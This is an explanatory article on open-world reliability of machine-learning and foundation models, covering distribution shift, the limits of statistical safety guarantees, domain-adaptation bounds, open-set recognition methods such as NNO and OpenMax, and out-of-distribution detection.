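# Open-world reliability of foundation models: why changing and adversarial environments need different safety guarantees

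## What does an ordinary safety guarantee assume, and how does an open world break it?

Open-world reliability is the study of whether a machine-learning system keeps working safely outside the conditions in which its developers tested it. An open world is a setting where kinds of inputs or events appear that the developers did not know about when they built the system. For example, a delivery robot might encounter a type of scooter that came on the market after its training, or an email assistant might open a message written to mislead it. Most testing instead relies on the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to a category the developers fixed in advance. Researchers in computer vision and in reinforcement learning (where a program learns which actions to take from rewards) have each found ways to state the problem mathematically, and people who build language-model agents and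 robots now face it too.

Foundation models make the problem hard to avoid because when one model serves thousands of uses, nobody can list in advance what people will feed into it. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) and means any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The most familiar examples are the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that read images and models that generate images or video. Broader training data helps because fewer inputs will differ from what the model was trained on. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that outsiders usually cannot inspect the training mixture, so it is hard to state which later uses it covers.

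### Distributions and the ways they shift

A distribution P assigns a probability to every case a system might meet, where a case is an input x together with its correct answer y. Testers see only a sample of cases, not P itself, and usually assume the sample is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case comes from the same P and no case influences another. Requests that a tester picks at random from last month's log come close to meeting this assumption, but fifty messages from one conversation don't, because each depends on the one before.

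Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it later meets. Yang and colleagues sort shifts by which part of P changes and which part stays put:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer to each input stays the same. A spam filter built on English mail starts to receive Spanish mail.
- Label shift: the mix of answers changes, while each answer goes with the same kinds of input as before. In an epidemic more of a clinic's patients have influenza, but influenza causes the symptoms it always did.
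- Concept shift: the right answer to the same input changes. To the question of which team Messi plays for, a model trained before 2023 may still give Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami.

These names help diagnose a shift, but they don't make a system safe under it. Zhao warns that each name is useful only if the part assumed to be stable is stable, and he gives a toy model of how a test can fail to detect that it isn't. Every input has a core feature, which always determines the label, and a shortcut feature, which agrees with the label at a rate that varies from place to place. Suppose the rate is 95% everywhere the developers collected data. A network that learns only the shortcut, because it is easier to learn, scores 95% on any test set from those places, however large, but only 5% in a place where the rate is 5%.

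### What the guarantee covers

An ordinary statistical guarantee has this form:

*With probability at least 1 − δ over a test sample drawn i.i.d. from P, the system's error rate on P is at most ε.*

P appears twice in that sentence. The 1 − δ accounts for luck in sampling from P. If many teams each drew a fresh test set and computed a bound with δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty would get a bound that was too low. The ε limits an average over cases, weighted by how often P produces them. A case that P almost never produces therefore adds almost nothing to the average, however badly the system handles it.

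Guarantees of this kind now exist for LLM judges, which are language models that classify another model's output as safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives a bound that combines the judge's error on the sample with a penalty. The penalty grows with the number of bits needed to describe how the developers adapted the judge, and shrinks as the sample grows. With the failure probability fixed at 5%, the bounds are tight enough to be informative across five judges and four benchmarks, without setting labelled data aside for validation. Lamb, Torr and Rudner state that the monitored model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and distribution of user prompts must all stay the same between certification and deployment. An operator can rewrite the system prompt in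 an afternoon, and if that or a change to any of the other conditions alters the certified distribution, the certificate needs recomputing.

Even when P stays fixed, such certificates need more data than one might expect. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies safety gates, which let a system act only when its prediction looks trustworthy and otherwise make it abstain, usually by handing the case to a person. Suppose the gate's true error rate is 5% on the cases it lets through and the target is 10%. For an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate at 95% confidence, the developer needs 179 such cases. If the developer wants a separate certificate for each of fifty groups (fifty tools, say), each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the target, each of the fifty needs 13,407. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which deals with language models that make decisions,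 400 test items were too few to certify a 5% risk in five of six runs with one model family, and the model then abstained on everything. A group with no examples, such as a category nobody has encountered yet, cannot get a certificate.

So the guarantee does not cover four situations. Later cases may come from a distribution other than P. New categories may appear, so that none of the answers the system can give is right; computer-vision researchers study this as open-set recognition. An opponent may choose the inputs and has no reason to choose them at random. The system's own actions may also change the inputs it receives next. In each situation, the guarantee remains true of P, but the system's inputs no longer come from P.

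*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) shows how badly a guarantee can fail when the test data differ from the calibration data. The method gives each input a set of candidate answers, calibrated so that the set misses the right answer at most 10% of the time. When the experimenters calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty in each of the twelve combinations they tried. An empty set cannot contain the right answer, so the miss rate was at least 96%. The theorem provides no certified warning when its assumption fails. A human operator could still have noticed this failure, because counting empty sets doesn't require knowing the right answers, but the effects of a milder shift might be less obvious.

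### A clean test and a missed hazard

Suppose a company tests a system on 3,000 cases and sees no failure. Which failure rates can it rule out? If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^3000. The company looks for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of so clean a result, and solves

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 2.996 / 3000 ≈ 0.1%.

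Under the general version, called the rule of three, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for an event's rate is about 3/n after n trials without the event. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and explained it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They examined published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The data were still compatible with such an injury in 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Drug safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

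Suppose the system's only flaw is that it always fails on one hazard, which makes up one case in 10,000 under P. The chance that 3,000 test cases contain no instance of this hazard is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. When that happens, the system passes and the company announces, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 0.1%. The announcement is correct, because the true rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the announced limit.

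The hazard then grows to 1% of cases, perhaps because the company enters a new market or a supplier changes its software. The system hasn't changed since the test, but it now fails on 1% of cases, which is ten times the bound and a hundred times the old rate. If someone learns to produce the hazard at will, the system fails on 100% of the inputs that person sends.

A clean test limits the system's overall failure rate under P. Each hazard contributes its share of cases multiplied by how often the system fails on it, and the overall rate is the sum of these contributions. The system can therefore stay within the limit while failing on every case of a particular hazard, provided that hazard's share is small enough, but in an open world the shares change.

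Testing 30,000 cases would give the company a 95% chance of meeting this hazard at least once. But the larger test would still have the same 74% chance of missing a hazard that makes up one case in 100,000, and an attacker who finds that hazard does just as much harm per attempt. If the system failed on a hazard only half the time, rather than every time, the damage after the shift would halve, but the chance of passing the test would rise to about 86%, since a milder flaw is harder to spot.

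A better reply is to test the hazard on its own. If the company stages 3,000 instances of it and the system handles them all, the rule of three limits the failure rate when the hazard occurs to about 0.1%, whether the hazard makes up one case in 10,000 or one in ten. This is clearly the right thing to do for known hazards, but the staged instances must resemble the later ones, which an opponent will try to prevent. Somebody must also have thought of the hazard beforehand, and in an open world that is impossible for some hazards.

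### Carrying a guarantee to a new distribution

Learning theorists have instead tried to extend the guarantee to new distributions mathematically. The standard starting point is a theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). In the paper, the source, S, is the distribution behind the training data, and the target, T, is the one the classifier is later used on. One of its examples is a spam filter that a company trains on mail from its current users and then gives to a new user.

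Let H be the class of classifiers from which the developers choose, and let h be any member of it that sorts inputs into two categories. Take m′ unlabelled inputs from each of the two distributions. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over those samples, for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4·√[(2d·log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ.

On the left stands the error on the target, the quantity that users care about. On the right:

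- ε_S(h) is the error on the source. Developers can estimate it with an ordinary labelled test set, and an ordinary guarantee stops here.
- d̂ is the estimated divergence between source and target, as classifiers in H can detect it. Take two classifiers from H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs; the better it does, the larger the divergence. This takes no correct answers, but it does take inputs from the target.
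- The square-root term is the price of estimating the divergence from finite samples. Here d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of flexibility: the largest number of points to which classifiers in H can assign labels in every possible combination.
- λ is the combined error, source plus target, of the single classifier in H that does best on both together. If the new user counts as spam the newsletters that everyone else wants, no classifier serves both sides and λ is large, however similar the mail looks.

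The theorem follows from a triangle inequality. The proof compares h with the best joint classifier on the target, then replaces their disagreement on the target with their disagreement on the source, which adds half the divergence to the bound. The joint classifier's source and target errors sum to λ.

Before deployment, developers can measure only the source error. Measuring the divergence requires target inputs. The new user's mail provides these on the first day, but nobody can collect inputs from an event that has not yet been encountered. Developers can compute the square-root term for any planned sample size, but it is of little use until the sample exists. Estimating λ requires correct labels for target inputs. Concept shift enters the bound through λ, so unlabelled data cannot reveal it. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some classifier does well in both domains, and they describe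 their bound as relative to that classifier's error rather than absolute.

In the hazard example, the formula gives the exact failure rate if the divergence is known. Suppose H contains both the company's flawed system and a perfect one, and only the hazard's share changes, from 0.01% to 1%. The source error is 0.01%, half the true divergence is 0.99%, and λ is zero, which adds up to the new failure rate of 1%. But estimating the divergence can take a lot of data. For a linear classifier on nine features, which has a VC dimension of 10, and with δ = 0.05, the square-root term falls to one percentage point only at about 60 million unlabelled inputs from each side. Modern networks are far more flexible, and Lamb and colleagues note that classical bounds based on VC dimension are typically vacuous for them, meaning that they permit error rates no better than guessing.

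Some researchers try to reduce the divergence by training a network to represent source and target inputs similarly. Zhao explains that this can backfire when the feature that distinguishes the domains also carries information about the right answer. Removing that feature lowers the divergence but raises λ, the part of the bound that can't be observed.

He also proves a result about inputs that the source never produces. Let A be a set of inputs with probability zero under the source and positive probability under the target. Two worlds can have the same correct answers everywhere outside A and opposite answers inside it. Source data look the same in both worlds, so a learner who has only source data must deliver the same classifier in both. On every input in A, that classifier is wrong in one world or the other, so in at least one world it errs on at least half of A. A larger model or source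 dataset would not change this, but an assumption that ties the answers inside A to those outside it would. Relying on broad pretraining in effect means assuming that some such tie exists. That assumption often seems to hold, judging by how well foundation models transfer to new tasks, but a test set from P cannot show whether it does.

### Non-stationary and adversarial environments

The Ben-David bound assumes that inputs are drawn i.i.d. from one fixed target distribution, but many deployments have no such distribution.

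In a non-stationary environment, the distribution or the rules keep changing regardless of the system, while in an adversarial environment an opponent chooses inputs in response to it. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether a different system would have received the same inputs. Messi's move to Miami, for example, would have happened whichever chatbot people were using. But a spammer who rewrites a message until it gets past the filter would have written something else if the filter had been different.

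Drift and an opponent call for different measurements. Under plain drift, the relevant measure is still the average failure rate over the current distribution. If the drift is slow, last week's cases are a decent guide, and the company can test again and publish a new bound. Against an opponent, the average loses most of its meaning. The company needs to know whether the opponent can produce an input that fails, and how much effort it takes to find one. This is why the same flaw led to a failure rate of 1% in one version of the hazard example and 100% in the other.

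Including attacks in the test set does not remove the difference. Lamb and colleagues allow the certified distribution to include adversarial prompts, and their bound then limits the judge's average error over that particular mixture of attacks. This bound is useful, but an attacker who studies the judge and sends only prompts that it fails to catch is no longer drawing from that mixture. Under the paper's conditions, a changed prompt distribution calls for a new certificate.

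A system's own behaviour can also change its data, which is a case between drift and attack. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) gives an example from electricity grids, where operators want to know whether the network would survive the loss of any single component. To save computation, a fast learned model scores each possible loss, and the controller skips the full check when the score falls below a threshold. If the threshold is chosen so that few of the skipped cases in historical data were dangerous, the guarantee fails in operation, because the controller's decisions affect the state of the grid and so change the cases it meets. Reweighting the historical data would help only if someone knew how much more or less likely each case had become, and nobody does. The paper's remedy is to calibrate on a fresh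 sample from actual operation.

LLM agents (language models that call tools and act over many steps) can face all of this at once. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists changes in outside tools' interfaces separately from the adversarial evolution of the environment, and adds that an agent's own actions can create feedback loops. Chatbots have a slower version of this loop, in which their answers influence users, who adapt their prompts, and automated evaluators shape the data for the next round of training. Zhao compares reliability under these conditions to monitoring a dynamical system rather than certifying a static classifier.

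A guarantee for a drifting environment needs an assumption about how the future relates to the past, such as a limit on how fast the environment changes. A guarantee against an opponent needs a threat model, which states what the opponent can see and alter. Zhao observes that natural shift does not supply one. Neither assumption can replace the other, and a remedy for drift may help an attacker. For example, a spam filter that retrains every night on whatever users mark as spam will keep up with changing mail, but a spammer with a few hundred accounts can supply part of its training data.

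## How did computer vision define and measure the unknown?

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, noticed that almost all published tests of vision systems relied on the closed-set assumption. They knew of no formal definition of the alternative, open-set recognition, so they wrote one. In open-set recognition, the test includes categories missing from training, and the system must name the known ones and reject the rest. One of their examples is a program that finds a single species of fish for biologists. Its developers can photograph that species many times but can't photograph everything else that might appear in front of the camera.

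They also proposed a number for how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)]

The target classes are those the system has to identify. If all three counts are equal, openness is zero. In one experiment with 88 test classes, openness was 42% when the classifiers had seen 30 negative classes in training and 82% when they had seen three. All three two-way classifiers did worse as openness increased. The formula is useful for comparing experiments, but it requires the number of test classes, which nobody knows once a system is released.

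### Open space risk

A standard classifier at the time was the support vector machine (SVM), which in its simplest form separates two categories with a flat boundary. Everything on one side of the boundary gets the same label, even points very far from any training example. An SVM trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds may well label a raccoon as a dog, because no training image required a boundary between dogs and raccoons.

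Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the training data open space, and they argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning any known label there. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts an input x as a member of the category, and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. The open space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

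The numerator is the volume of the accepted region that lies in open space, and the denominator is the volume of the whole accepted region. Training should then find the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ·R_E(f),

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts. Minimising R_E alone would allow the SVM's endless dog side. A classifier with no open space risk at all would accept only inputs close to a training example and would reject many genuine dogs.

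Their own attempt at this trade-off, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the SVM's boundary and accepts only inputs that fall between the two. In the main experiment, the classifiers were trained on one category plus a few images from five others, then tested on 87 negative categories. Scheirer and colleagues scored them by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that belong to the category) and recall (the share of the category's members that the classifier accepts). Accuracy would have been misleading, because a classifier that finds one of 100 true examples and rejects everything else is 99.9% accurate if the test also holds 100,000 negatives. Across this test and a harder one with 212 categories, the 1-vs-set machines beat ordinary linear SVMs by a statistically significant margin in all but one comparison.

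### Open-world recognition

A system that rejects the same new object every day for a year is safe in a sense, but not very useful. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, therefore asked for a system that also learns what it has rejected. Their definition has these parts:

- A recogniser scores each input against every known category, and each scoring function must keep open space risk under control. A novelty detector reads the scores and decides whether the input is unknown, in which case it gets the label 0.
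- A labelling process assigns proper categories to the inputs labelled 0. In principle a machine could do this, but Bendale and Boult assume a person.
- An incremental learner adds a scoring function for each new category without retraining the whole system.

They also supply an algorithm that meets the definition, Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO). It extends a much older method, nearest class mean, which averages the feature vectors of each category's training images and gives a new image the category with the closest average. NNO adds a limit on distance. The score of an input x for category i is

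f_i(x) = (1/V)·(1 − d(x, μ_i)/τ),

where μ_i is the category's mean, d is the distance after a linear transformation learned from the first categories, τ is the limit, and V is the volume of a ball of radius τ. The score is positive only within τ of the mean. If no category gives a positive score, NNO labels the input unknown. V is the same for every category, so it never affects which one wins.

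Bendale and Boult chose τ by treating some training categories as known and the rest as unknown, then finding the value that best separated the two groups. So τ depends on how far the categories they treated as unknown were from the known ones.

### A two-category example

In a simplified example, a delivery robot is trained to recognize only bicycles and pushchairs, and each image is a point in the plane. The bicycles have their mean at (0, 0) and the pushchairs at (4, 0). Points within 1 unit of either mean count as close to the training data, and all other points count as open space. The NNO limit τ is 1.5.

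Most neural networks end in a softmax, a function that turns the scores for the known categories into probabilities that sum to 1. Nearest class mean can use one too. With squared distances, the probability of "bicycle" at a point (x, y) is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(8 − 4x))).

At (1, 0), on the edge of the bicycle data, this gives 98.2%. At (1, 100) it also gives 98.2%, because the formula does not contain y. At (−10, 0), ten units from the nearest mean, the probability is 100% to twenty decimal places. The softmax only compares the two categories, so a point far from both can still get a high probability for the closer one.

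Raising the threshold therefore does very little. Here are the accepted areas for "bicycle" within 100 units of the bicycle mean, along with the open space risk:

| Rule for accepting "bicycle" | Accepted area | Open space risk |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability above 50% | 16,108 | 99.98% |
| Softmax probability above 98.2% | 15,908 | 99.98% |
| Slab between x = −1 and x = 1 | 400 | 99.2% |
| NNO with τ = 1.5 | 7.1 | 56% |
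| NNO with τ = 1 | 3.1 | 0% |

The 1-vs-set machine's slab accepts far less area than the softmax rules, but it is endless in one direction, so nearly all of what it accepts is still far from the data. Scheirer and colleagues put the slab's risk at zero by comparing its volume with that of the whole ball. But their own ratio compares the accepted volume far from the data with the total accepted volume, and by that measure the risk approaches 100% as the ball grows.

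A new type of scooter comes on the market, and its images fall around (0, 5). The softmax classifies them as bicycles with a probability of 99.97%. NNO measures a distance of 5 to the bicycles and 6.4 to the pushchairs, both over the limit, and labels them 0. The robot stores the images, and at the end of the week an employee looks through them and creates a third category, "scooter". The incremental learner computes the mean of the labelled images, (0, 5), and adds it to the list without changing the bicycle and pushchair means. The next scooter appears at (0.5, 4.5), which is 0.7 from the new mean, so the robot recognises it.

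This cycle misses unknown objects that fall inside the region accepted for a known category. Suppose that electric bicycles, which the robot ought to treat differently because they are faster, fall around (0, 1.2). NNO accepts them as bicycles, so the employee never sees them and nobody creates the category. Open space risk weighs regions by volume because the frequencies of unknown categories are unknown, but real unknowns aren't spread evenly through space, and many look like something familiar. A low open space risk therefore describes the shape of the accepted region and sets no limit on the error rate for the unknowns that actually turn up.

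### Why a threshold on the output isn't enough

Bendale and Boult prove that if a score decreases with distance from the known data, some threshold on it reduces open space risk to any desired level. The same holds for sums of such scores with non-negative weights. They add that the classifier may hardly generalise at the threshold with zero risk, as in the last row of the table.

A softmax probability does not meet the condition because it need not fall as an input moves away from the data. Its normalisation also assumes that the known categories are the only ones. According to Bendale and Boult, thresholding a convolutional network's outputs and rejecting the inputs nearest an SVM's boundary both fail for the same reason. The SVM method removes doubtful cases between categories but keeps inputs far from the data.

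They tested NNO on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In the largest test, the system learned 500 categories, 300 of them added after the initial training, and was then tested on images from those 500 and from 500 it had never seen. NNO improved on nearest class mean by almost 74%. This comparison somewhat overstates NNO's advantage, because plain nearest class mean cannot reject anything and so gets every unknown image wrong. But in a smaller test, nearest class mean did about as badly with a softmax threshold as without one. Learning the transformation took 15 to 22 hours, while adding a category only required averaging its images.

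### OpenMax brings the idea to deep networks

The NNO experiments used hand-designed image features, which deep networks were already replacing. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) proposed OpenMax, which can replace the softmax layer in a trained network. OpenMax uses the scores that the network would normally pass to softmax, one per category. The pattern of scores contains information that the top score alone does not. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and large fish, while an artificial image built to be classified as a hammerhead often does not.

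For each category, OpenMax averages the score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the distances of the images farthest from that average (20 per category worked best), following extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions. OpenMax uses these distributions to estimate how likely a new image is to be an outlier for each of its ten top-scoring categories. It moves a corresponding part of each score to an extra category called "unknown", and rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

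The test set had 80,000 images: 50,000 from the network's 1,000 categories, 15,000 from categories that ImageNet's organisers had dropped after 2010, and 15,000 artificial "fooling" images that people cannot recognise but networks classify with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than a softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3%) than the unmodified network.

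OpenMax performs only modestly better than a thresholded softmax, even though it has a proven bound on open space risk and the softmax doesn't. One reason is that the bound applies in the space of the network's scores. If the network gives a new kind of shark nearly the same scores as a known one, the new shark isn't in open space, so the bound doesn't cover it. Bendale and Boult make the same point about close relatives of known categories, and about adversarial images that an attacker has altered slightly to resemble a neighbouring category. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) also criticises OpenMax for not improving the features themselves.

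The test set also included categories that weren't really unknown. *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) found that many of the roughly 360 dropped categories were known categories under new names, or subtypes of them, as with axe and hatchet. Only 166 were new. The test would have scored a network that labeled a picture of an axe "hatchet" as failing to detect an unknown.

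### Softmax scores as a detector, and how to grade one

The plain softmax does surprisingly well in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The method uses the highest softmax probability as a familiarity score and treats inputs with low scores as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from outside the training distribution. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its method was still not trivial to beat five years later.

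Hendrycks and Gimpel evaluate the score by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

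| Network trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in 10 categories | Photographs of scenes | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 85% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 75% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61% |

The digit network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% on random noise, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the scores still helped separate digits from noise, even though they were not reliable as probabilities. The results were worst for weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the training data.

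This is consistent with Bendale and Boult's objection, which concerns everything a threshold would accept, including regions that contain no test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel measure how well the score ranks images in particular collections, and a detector can do well on all of those collections while still accepting an unbounded region. In practice many unfamiliar images do get lower scores, so the score is worth using. But an AUROC of 95% on scenes measures performance only on scenes, just as an ordinary error rate measures performance only on the test distribution P. Learning to recognise unknowns in general is harder, and theorists have found limits on a detector's ability to do it.

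AUROC also averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one, so researchers often report the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance as well. This is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, and a lower rate is better.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different false-positive rates when their thresholds are set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. If a detector ranks 90% of familiar inputs above every unfamiliar one and the other 10% below them all, its AUROC is 90%. But accepting 95% of familiar inputs requires a threshold below all the unfamiliar ones, so its false-positive rate is 100%. A detector that ranks 10% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar one and the other 90% below them all also has an AUROC of 90%, but its false-positive rate is 10%.

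Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the workload of the people who review the rejections does. Suppose the better of these two detectors runs on 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It catches 90 of them but also rejects 5% of the 99,900 familiar inputs, or 4,995, so fewer than one in fifty rejections is actually unfamiliar. A company that pays people to review the rejections will be tempted to loosen the threshold.

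### Unknown objects in a scene

*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) extended Bendale and Boult's cycle to detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. Detection adds a new difficulty because the training images can contain unlabelled objects. If the annotators marked only cars and people, the detector learns to treat any scooters in the images as background. It may then ignore scooters even after seeing a thousand of them in training, which for a moving robot is arguably worse than calling them bicycles.

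Their system, ORE, builds on a detector whose first stage proposes regions that look like objects of any kind. During training, ORE takes the proposals that look most like objects but overlap no labelled one, and labels them "unknown". It also pulls the feature vectors of each category together and pushes different categories apart, so that new categories have room between them. To separate known from unknown objects it computes an energy from the scores g_i for the known categories:

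E = −T·log Σ exp(g_i / T),

where T is a constant. Unlike the softmax, the energy depends on the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them. With two categories and T = 1, the scores 10 and 2 give the same softmax probabilities as 1 and −7, namely 99.97% and 0.03%. But the energies are about −10 and −1, and the higher one suggests an unknown object. This is an improvement on the softmax, though not a bound on open space risk, since a fooling image that drives up one score will also have a low energy.

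The benchmark that grew out of this work divides 80 everyday categories into four groups of 20, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Open World Object Detection*. A detector learns one group at a time. Testers measure the share of unknown objects it finds and score it on known objects by mean average precision, which summarises precision across recall levels and then averages over categories.

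ORE's first results depended partly on a set of extra images in which someone had marked the unknown objects. ORE needs these images to tell known energies from unknown ones, but *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) points out that it also continued to train on them. When the experimenters removed that training, mean average precision on known categories fell from 58.45 to 53.96, and ORE labelled many known objects as unknown. Their own detector outperformed ORE without using any such images. ORE is an extreme case, but NNO and OpenMax also use sample unknowns to set their thresholds, and unknowns that developers already have examples of are easier to handle than those they have never seen.

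*Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) still uses energies for this task. With vision-language models, which compare images with text, a user can instead add a category by naming it, but this only helps once somebody knows the name.

### Has the batch changed?

All these methods assess one input at a time. Jafarzadeh and colleagues, who include Boult, instead asked whether the share of unknown inputs had risen. A company might know that its classifier performs acceptably when 1% of uploaded images are unfamiliar and want a warning when the figure reaches 5%. It can't measure accuracy directly because it has no correct labels for the new images. Formally, the task is to decide whether the distribution of the probability that an input is unknown has shifted by more than a chosen amount since a trusted period.

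Even with a perfect detector of individual unknowns, it is hard to tell from one batch that their rate has changed. If the normal rate is 1%, an alarm that goes off at two or more unknowns in a batch of 100 images would go off by chance in about 26% of normal batches. If the rate doubled to 2%, the alarm would still miss the change in about 40% of batches.

The experimenters used a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with the 166 new categories as unknowns. Each test was a stream of 4,000 images, processed in batches of 100. In the first half 1% of the images were unknown. In the second half the share rose to a level between 2% and 25%, and for each of the 24 levels they ran 10,000 tests. They compared several kinds of alarm:

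- The baseline averages the highest softmax probabilities in a batch and reacts when the average drops.
- A second method looks at the spread of the scores as well. It fits a truncated bell curve to them and measures how far this has moved from the curve for trusted data. For ordinary bell curves, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in the batch against m and s in the trusted data, the measure is log(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − ½, which is zero when the two match. The experimenters applied it both to softmax scores and to those of the Extreme Value Machine, an open-set classifier that, like OpenMax, models distances with Weibull distributions.
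- Another counts only the images that the Extreme Value Machine rates as probably unknown. It adds up how far each exceeds a cut-off, and reacts when the average is larger than the expected share of unknowns can explain. Unlike the bell-curve measure, it reacts only when the share grows.

With batches of 100, all the newer methods performed about equally well, and far better than the average softmax score. With batches of 20 or 25, the methods based on the Extreme Value Machine worked better than the one that fits a bell curve to softmax scores. When the threshold was strict enough to prevent all false alarms, the best method missed the change in 5.68% of tests. Even when a quarter of the images were unknown, the alarm did not always come on time. Jafarzadeh and colleagues attribute these failures to overlap between the features of known and unknown images, which also limits OpenMax.

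A batch alarm addresses part of the problem in the hazard example, where a flaw became dangerous because its share of cases grew from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The alarm could warn a company of such growth even if nobody had named the hazard, provided the hazard's inputs look unfamiliar to the network. The growth in that example, about one percentage point, is roughly the same as the smallest increase in the experiment. Larger batches would make the alarm more sensitive but delay the warning. The method also does not help against a single dangerous input, because that input adds only one unknown to its batch.

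## Can a model tell that an input is unfamiliar, and do larger models do it better?

Researchers have tested the detectors described so far on existing collections of unfamiliar images. A developer would prefer a guarantee that a method, given enough familiar examples, learns to reject any kind of unfamiliar input. Ordinary classification has a similar guarantee. A learner choosing from a class of classifiers with finite VC dimension gets close to the best one in the class if it has enough examples, whatever the distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that OOD detection has no equivalent guarantee without assumptions about the unknown inputs, and worked out which assumptions are enough.

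### What a learner can get from familiar examples alone

In this setting, every training example comes from a distribution of known inputs. At test time, a fraction α of the inputs comes from a second distribution of unknown inputs. Neither α nor this second distribution is available during training. The learner must classify each known input and reject each unknown one. Detection counts as learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best classifier in the hypothesis class, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

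Let R_in(h) be the error of a classifier h on known inputs and R_out(h) its error on unknown ones. Detection is learnable only if, for every α from 0 up to 1,

min_h [(1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)] = (1 − α)·min_h R_in(h) + α·min_h R_out(h),

where min_h is the lowest value that classifiers in the class can reach or approach. The left side is the lowest error that a single classifier can achieve on the mixture. The right side is the error one would get if somebody sorted the inputs beforehand and gave each pile to the classifier that handles it best. The two sides are equal only if one classifier is about as good as possible at both jobs.

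The condition is necessary because the training data contain no information about α. The algorithm therefore returns the same classifier whether unknowns are rare or common, and the error of a fixed classifier is linear in α. If the algorithm approaches the lowest possible error at every α, that minimum must also be linear in α.

It fails as soon as some input could be either known or unknown. The delivery robot has learned to recognise bicycles and pushchairs but not electric bicycles. Some electric bicycles hide the battery inside the frame, so the same photograph could show either kind. As in the proof by Fang and colleagues, suppose the robot only ever sees this one photograph. A classifier that accepts it makes no mistakes on ordinary bicycles, and a classifier that rejects it makes none on electric ones, so the right side of the equation is zero. But any single classifier has to do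 one or the other. Its error on the mixture is α, the share of electric bicycles, if it accepts, and 1 − α if it rejects. If 1% of these photographs show electric bicycles, the robot should accept and will be wrong 1% of the time. If 90% do, it should reject and will be wrong 10% of the time. Training only on ordinary bicycles gives the robot no information about which case applies, and if it accepts in the second case, it will be wrong 90% of the time.

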